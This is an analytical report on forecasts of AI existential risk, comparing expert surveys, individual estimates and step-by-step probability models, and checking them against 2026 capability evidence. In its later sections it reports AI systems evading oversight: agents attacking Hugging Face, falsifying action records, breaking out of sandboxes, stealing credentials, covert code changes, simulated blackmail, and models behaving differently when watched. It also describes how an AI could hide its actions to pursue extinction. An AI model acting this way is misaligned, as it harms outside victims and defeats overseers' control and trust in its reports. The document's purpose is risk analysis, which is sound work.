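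These effects make it risky to rely on the survey's exact numbers. The survey still shows that concern about existential risk was common among people who publish AI research, not only among the few dozen who enter tournaments. But it recorded opinions from late 2023, and those opinions were about the long run. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% over a century could fully agree with the Lords committee's three-year and ten-year judgements.

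### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years, which lets the institute see how their opinions change.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AGI would arrive. It uses a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

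If these dates are right, most of the danger from AGI would come well after February 2034, when the Lords committee's ten-year period ends. The superforecasters also gave slightly earlier dates than the experts this time, whereas in 2022 they had thought AGI by 2030 much less likely than the experts did. The two projects used different definitions and different people, but superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022.

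In the next wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of people within a five-year period, nearly the same event as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these estimates, which the panel gave only on the assumption of a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

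| Speed of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (median expert) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (median expert) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by more than twelve for 2030 and by five for the two later dates. This makes sense if most of the near-term danger comes from very capable systems arriving before governments and companies have adapted. Some panellists thought that smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before a death toll on this scale became possible, which is more plausible for 2100 than for 2030.

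A single figure for 2030 would require knowing how likely the experts thought each scenario was. The 23% for the rapid scenario in the panel's first results is the share of panellists the experts predicted would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world, not the probability they gave it. An expert who was 60% sure that progress would be slow might expect nearly all the panellists to say so in 2030, or might expect them to be evenly split. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of the figure in *Introducing LEAP*.

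The overall figure for 2030 should still lie between 0.08% and 1% if intermediate progress carries intermediate risk. The 0.35% that AI experts gave in 2022 falls within this range, so experts do not seem to have dramatically changed their view of the total risk by 2030. But by mid-2026 fewer than five of the original eight years remained, and the same total over a shorter period means a higher risk per year.

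The wave also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which the Lords committee had also described as a route to catastrophe.

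The 2035 figure is the closest any of these projects comes to a ten-year forecast. It should not be used as the probability of an existential disaster, because the event it covers could kill fewer people than a train crash. But it suggests that the specialists expected serious harm from AI to become fairly likely within the Lords committee's longer horizon.

### A five-year study and a prediction platform

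A group of researchers that included MIT FutureTech, a centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts about AI risks over the next five years. The experts rated each risk anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports that the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophic outcome if nobody acts to reduce them. With pragmatic measures, five kinds of risk passed that threshold.

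These figures look far more alarming than the tournament's largely because they include smaller disasters. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a sufficiently expensive wave of fraud would qualify without killing anyone. The panel's smaller harm event has a similar financial threshold and also received a double-digit probability. The near-term medians drop to 1% or less when the event is the death of a tenth of humanity.

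Hadshar quotes the tournament's figures for 2100 alongside those from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. The Metaculus figures are 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity and 1.9% for extinction. Both lie between the tournament medians for superforecasters and experts.

### The missing ten-year figure

The tournament's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 limit what its participants could consistently have said about ten years, because a disaster can't be less likely by 2034 than by 2030, or more likely by 2034 than by 2050. If the AI experts were consistent, their median for February 2034 would lie between 0.02% and 1.1% for extinction, and between 0.35% and 5% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' ranges are 0.0001% to 0.03% for extinction and 0.01% to 0.73% for catastrophe. Spreading the experts' added risk evenly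 between 2030 and 2050 would put their 2034 medians at about 0.2% for extinction and 1% for catastrophe.

All of these numbers fit the everyday meaning of the Lords committee's "highly likely" better than the yardstick's 10% to 20%, but they predate the AI results that both groups failed to foresee. None of these studies gives a median for existential disaster in the full sense within ten years. The tournament and the panel used short horizons but left out permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts survey included without a short horizon.

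| Source | Forecasts made | Group | Event | Horizon | Median | Ten-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | October 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2030; 2050 | 0.02%; 1.1% | None |
| Hadshar | October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2030; 2050 | 0.0001%; 0.03% | None |
| Hadshar | October 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.35%; 5% | None |
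| Hadshar | October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.01%; 0.73% | None |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Late 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | None |
| *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* | Late 2025 | Experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or collapse of democracy | Five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, if nobody acts | None |
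| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.08%; 1% | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 1%; 5% | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | About 31% by 2035 (implied) |
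| Metaculus, in Hadshar | Quoted beside the 2022 results | Platform users | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 1.9% | None |

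## Why do estimates for the next ten years range from near zero to one in three?

Individual researchers have given the ten-year figures that the surveys lack. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which means getting its aims and behaviour to match what people intend. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he also called the risk from existing models low, so nearly all of his estimate depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

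Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, gave a higher figure at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports that he saw a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years without anyone instructing it to. "It depends on what we do next," he said. If his figure assumes that companies keep building AI as they do now, his overall estimate should be somewhat lower, unless he is sure they will not change course. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) gives the same one in three as the chance of either extinction or a "catastrophic derailment" of civilisation. Humanity might recover from a derailment, so Turner's figure may include disasters that Hubinger's leaves out.

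Both estimates are personal views. Turner called his an intuitive assessment, and Financial Express pointed out that Hubinger's is not an official Anthropic forecast.

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. He gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with 1% or 50%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, also without giving a number.

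Most of the other well-known figures cover a different period or don't specify one. Two Axios articles, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), collect several of them, and Fortune (2026) gives the period for Hinton's estimate.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | About one in three | AI kills humanity, or derails civilisation | Ten years |
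| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Thirty years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | None given |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | None given |

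If the risk Hinton estimates were constant over the thirty years, it would be between 3.5% and 7% for the first ten. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the risk is "not zero" and declined to go further.

The near-zero estimates come mainly from forecasters. The superforecasters' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply at most a 0.03% chance of extinction by early 2034. The sceptics in a 2023 project put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, so a ten-year estimate above that would contradict their own forecast.

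### Commercial motives

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, said the posts shocked her. She suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as AI companies race to list on the stock market. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, which fits her suspicion. When a company says its technology is dangerous enough to end humanity, it also advertises how powerful that technology is. Critics add that the largest companies may want regulation that would protect them from competitors.

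Yet Hall also said she would plead with investors to stay away from a company with such values, which would be a strange goal for marketing. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks this protects him from the charge of profiting. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, so the suspicion is harder to dismiss in his case. Turner believes commercial interests favor downplaying the risks. He compared the parts of the industry that call the risks fake to the tobacco companies that lied about lung cancer.

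Anthropic also warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The warning is weak evidence about motive either way, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose any serious risk it can think of.

The numbers may be wrong even if every warning is sincere. Forlini's more useful complaint is that Coxon offered no documents or specific incidents that an outsider could check. The ten-year probabilities have the same weakness. Neither Hubinger nor Turner published a calculation with his figure, so a critic cannot tell which assumptions to dispute.

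### Splitting the claim into steps

One way to locate the disagreement is to split the claim into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this for one route to catastrophe by 2070. The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

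| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% |
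| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022, a year after making the report public, he raised it to above 10%.

A ten-year version needs only four steps: AI systems far more capable than today's arrive within ten years, some of them have aims that conflict with ours, people fail to control them, and the outcome is extinction or otherwise permanent. The two columns below are illustrations, not any real person's estimates.

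| Step | Worried case | Sceptical case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more capable systems within ten years | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Aims that conflict with ours | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Failure of human control | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Extinction or another permanent outcome | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |
| All four | 12.6% | 0.005% | 2,520 |

The worried case gives a probability close to Hubinger's figure, and the sceptical case gives one in 20,000. The two cases differ by at most a factor of twelve on any single step, but the differences multiply to a factor of about 2,500. Timelines get most of the public attention but contribute least to the gap. A sceptic who accepted the worried timeline and changed nothing else would move from 0.005% to 0.0175%. To reach Turner's one in three, a forecaster would need probabilities averaging about 76% across the steps.

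These steps leave out deliberate misuse. Someone could use AI to make a pathogen even if the AI had no aims of its own, so a full estimate would have to add that risk.

### Does multiplying make the answer too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has called this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages and is reluctant to give any of them a very high probability. Ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%. People also tend to estimate each stage without taking into account that the earlier ones would already have happened, and they forget other routes to the same result.

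The two cases above show how large the error can be. Suppose someone thinks the worried case and the sceptical case are equally likely to be right. The risk is then the average of 12.6% and 0.005%, or about 6.3%. If that person instead averages the two columns at each step and multiplies the results (0.45, 0.275, 0.35 and 0.325), the risk comes out at only 1.4%.

Multiplying the probabilities is sound as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If far more capable systems have arrived, the worried case is more likely to be right, which raises the probability of every later step. The correct figures in this example are 0.45, 0.4, 0.586 and 0.597, which multiply to 6.3%. Carlsmith made each of his premises conditional on the earlier ones and added an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps.

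Splitting a claim into steps can also correct the opposite error, since a vivid story about AI taking over may feel more likely than the combined probability of its steps. But the estimate still depends on which outcome is split. A worried forecaster could list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, and multiplying those probabilities would make survival look improbable.

### Timelines

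In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander published a scenario in which AI surpasses human intelligence in 2027 (Fortune, 2025). Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimate Gan used in his model. By late 2025 he had moved his median for AGI to around 2030, and the group has since revised its dates in both directions. A three-year delay changes a three-year forecast much more than a ten-year one, because someone who expects AGI around 2030 can still give the first step, AGI arriving within ten years, a probability well above one half.

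The 2026 expert panel expected AGI much later, with a median of 2050, but its definition required AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could be dangerous without meeting that standard. In an essay quoted by CBS News, he wrote that AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities. On that view, a system that excelled at hacking and biology could be dangerous even if it failed at half of all office jobs.

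Sceptics in the 2023 project argued that an AI that beat people at most mental work would still need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many less common tasks would still require humans. If they are right, AI could meet the panel's definition years before it could threaten everyone.

Insiders have also raised false alarms. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. One failed prediction is little evidence about the next ten years, but it is a reason not to defer to people on timing just because they have seen unreleased models. (The evidence on self-improvement since then belongs with the record of what AI systems have done.)

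### Aims that conflict with ours

The argument for the second step is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans well can pursue its goal more effectively if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. If that goal is even somewhat wrong, the system has a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to outwit the people containing it.

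The argument does not show that AI systems will have such goals. Developers train a model by rewarding certain behaviour, and the model may learn to get the reward in a way they did not intend. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, since a system could have a bad goal without seeking power to achieve it. It found the evidence at the time concerning but inconclusive.

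Developers now have more evidence from experiments. Anthropic's researchers found models engaging in simulated blackmail, covertly changing code and assisting fraud, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. In another experiment, reported by Financial Express, researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in the reward system. During later cyber tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task.

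These results make it hard to argue that trained models will simply do what their developers want. But the researchers designed the situations to see whether bad behaviour would appear. An attack on a server to finish one task does not show that the model has a harmful aim that persists across tasks, which a long campaign against humanity would probably require.

Critics also dispute the theory behind the misalignment argument. One version of the argument holds that far more possible goals would lead an AI to deceive its trainers than to be honest with them, so training is likely to produce a deceiver. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on any data they have not seen. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than work on it, yet trained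 networks usually work. They conclude that training must strongly favour some solutions over others, so the number of possible goals of each kind is little guide to which kind training will produce.

This objection to counting seems right, but it leaves open whether training favours the goals people want. The experiments on reward suggest that training sometimes favours other goals. A forecaster could reasonably put the probability of this step well above 0.05 but below 0.5.

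The estimate for this step also depends on how the step is worded. If companies run many different systems, the chance that some of them have bad aims is higher than the chance that any particular one does. But people would still have the help of all the other systems against those few, so a higher estimate at this step is a reason for a lower one at the next.

### Keeping control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for expecting people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. The spread is slow because organisations have to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings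 and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, which would give people time to notice failures while they were still small.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only as much harm as its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people decide how much access to give. Engineers already limit unreliable software and untrustworthy staff by restricting permissions, monitoring what they do, and installing automatic cut-offs. None of these methods requires the system to have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a system that took instructions in a dangerously literal way would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

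In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project reply that people have adopted AI much faster than this account suggests, often informally and without waiting for their employers to reorganise. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research before releasing it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay the use of AI to improve AI.

The argument from small failures works only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes are low as when they are high. A system that could tell tests from real use might do every minor job properly and misbehave later. Turner has raised this concern about current models, which may behave differently when observed.

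Control also depends on people using the safeguards that exist. Turner said a researcher at a leading AI company told him that colleagues no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had built another AI to monitor the first. According to Eastern Eye, Anthropic has said that it struggled to check new training environments as quickly as it created them, and that it froze and overhauled part of the system. This gives some support to both sides, because the company let its safeguards fall behind but noticed in time to stop and repair them.

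Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that people who built superintelligence without better alignment would "permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die". That outcome would still not be extinction. His prediction is also conditional, so it gives no ten-year probability by itself. He gives a high estimate for the third step, but might give a much lower one for the first.

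### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether an AI that tried to cause human extinction could succeed. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by looking for such scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

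The team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not target everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to infect or kill the communities that isolated themselves.

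The team ruled out ordinary climate change because people could move as far as the poles. It did not rule out much stronger greenhouse gases, which industry can already make and which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the planet uninhabitable. The AI would have to arrange the production of that much gas without the world's monitors detecting it.

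Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep going after society had collapsed. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer finds extinction very hard to achieve but "not absurd", and gives no probability or date.

The study gives good reason to assign a low probability to extinction within ten years, even if control fails, because an AI would have to gain all these abilities and then carry out an enormous project before 2036. It gives less reason to be confident that existential risk as a whole is low, because an AI could take control without killing everyone, as human conquerors have done. Once people could no longer resist, the AI might kill the survivors over centuries or leave them alive. In either case,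 humanity would have permanently lost control over its future.

The probability of the last step therefore depends heavily on how existential risk is defined. A value of 0.6 is easier to defend if permanent disempowerment counts, while 0.05 is closer to what the RAND study by Vermeer's team suggests for extinction alone. Hubinger's 10% is for AI killing all humans, the outcome that the RAND study found so difficult to bring about.

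### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists whom the effective altruism community and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had suggested. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

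The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse that left the population below one million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. A large population living permanently under AI control would not have counted.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of that small movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

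The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments did not move the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations would. Several more years of progress without such abilities would reassure the concerned group. Near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, made little difference to either side.

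Even the answer to the METR question would not bring the groups much closer. The institute expected it to narrow the gap between the pair of participants with a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%. Several questions together might do more, but the institute did not know how much their answers would overlap. It concluded that the 2030 questions it had examined did not explain most of the disagreement about 2100.

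The institute traced the rest to longer-term expectations that closely match the four steps: how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop lethal goals, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned at 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

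The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole millennium because they assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought instead of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and placed most of the risk before 2100.

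Much of the risk that the concerned group foresees probably also lies more than ten years away. Half of its members gave 2045 or later as the date when AI would displace humans, so a typical member could have put the risk of catastrophe well below Hubinger's 10% by 2033 and still put it at one in five by the end of the century.

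## How has the three-year forecast fared against what AI systems have done since?

The committee's three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. By early December 2026, no existential disaster had happened, and no event caused by AI appears to have reached the committee's threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins to computer systems. In a September letter described by MeriTalk, ten members of the US Congress urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

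Deaths on that scale would be hard to overlook, but damage is harder to rule out because the cost of a cyberattack falls on many organisations and investigators may not be able to tell how much AI contributed. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted November's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. His statement doesn't establish how much of the harm would have happened without AI.

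The forecast has about two months left. Even if the chance of it failing were as high as 1% a month, it would have a 98% chance of holding until the end, so the committee will very probably be proved right.

The forecast deserves only a little credit for the absence of a catastrophe, because three safe years were likely even if the worried forecasters are right, particularly if the risk rises each year. The committee's reasons are easier to test than its conclusion. It had heard that AI could not carry out long-term plans and that nobody had built a destructive cyber tool able to act semi-autonomously and improve itself. It also thought developers might start automating AI development.

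### Longer tasks

METR measures something close to the planning ability that Stuart Russell told the committee was missing. Its staff time skilled people on a set of software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

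| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The last value is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few to test where it would fail. But even at 5 hours, the horizon would have doubled every five to six months since GPT-4.

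The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that the newest models are very good at coding, but thinks people read too much into the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that it covers only software and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An agent that had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of twenty tasks in a row, and could not correct its mistakes, would complete all twenty about 1% of the time.

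The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. These differences matter a great deal for existential risk because a plan to overcome human resistance would involve opponents who react, and one mistake could alert them. METR's results show that AI systems can now work through many steps of a software task, but they are weak evidence about whether a system could carry out the kind of plan Russell had in mind.

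Records of work inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers give it. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The companies reported the underlying data themselves, but have little commercial reason to make their models look weak.

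Naam calculates that horizon estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, which would take two years at the benchmark's past pace. Naam replies that the real-world horizon is not growing at that pace. At OpenAI, it rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate directly from the benchmark to months-long projects.

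### Autonomous cyber operations

AISI tests AI models on cyber tasks, a skill that the House of Lords committee named as a possible route to catastrophe. The leading models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That year a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that requires up to ten years of experience.

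AISI also found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. Doubling every five months multiplies the length by 5.3 in a year, compared with 2.8 when it doubles every eight months.

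These results come from tests, and real targets have defenders. But ITPro also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise could be due to victims recognising AI's involvement more often. The committee had expected language models to make existing crimes easier before they created new kinds of danger, which fits events so far. The semi-autonomous part of the tool it described is now much closer to reality, but AISI's results do not show a cyber tool improving itself.

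The committee also thought that someone planning a biological attack would still need some expertise. But by late 2025, AISI had found that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. This removes one obstacle of several, since an attacker would still need materials and facilities.

Safeguards improved over the same period. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours to find one for a later generation. They still got round the safeguards of every system they tested.

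### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reviewed the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk. The reviewers also found that agents had falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, but described the falsification as small-scale.

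The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The public therefore learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also disclosed that agents left a test environment and hacked another organisation.

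These incidents are much better evidence about control than the laboratory experiments on misbehaviour, because the victims were real and the developers had not intended the attacks. Several ordinary safeguards failed together at OpenAI. The isolation did not hold, and for three days nobody stopped hundreds of agents. The committee had wanted powers to suspend the release of a dangerous model or recall it, but these would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face because it happened during internal testing.

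The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, a narrow aim tied to one test. OpenAI could contain the agents once it knew what they had done. A system that threatened humanity would have to stay hidden for far longer, gain control of physical systems, and keep going while people tried to stop it. Someone who had put the chance of a failure of human control at 0.1, as in the sceptical case, should probably raise it after 2026, but has little reason to change the 0.05 for such a failure ending in extinction or another permanent outcome.

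### AI that helps to build AI

Companies now use AI throughout their own research, but people disagree about how much faster it makes them. Anthropic has published several estimates of its speedup, all based on its own data. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

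In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that the company called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and the later card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave about 1.7.

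METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports the results, which supersede the September estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

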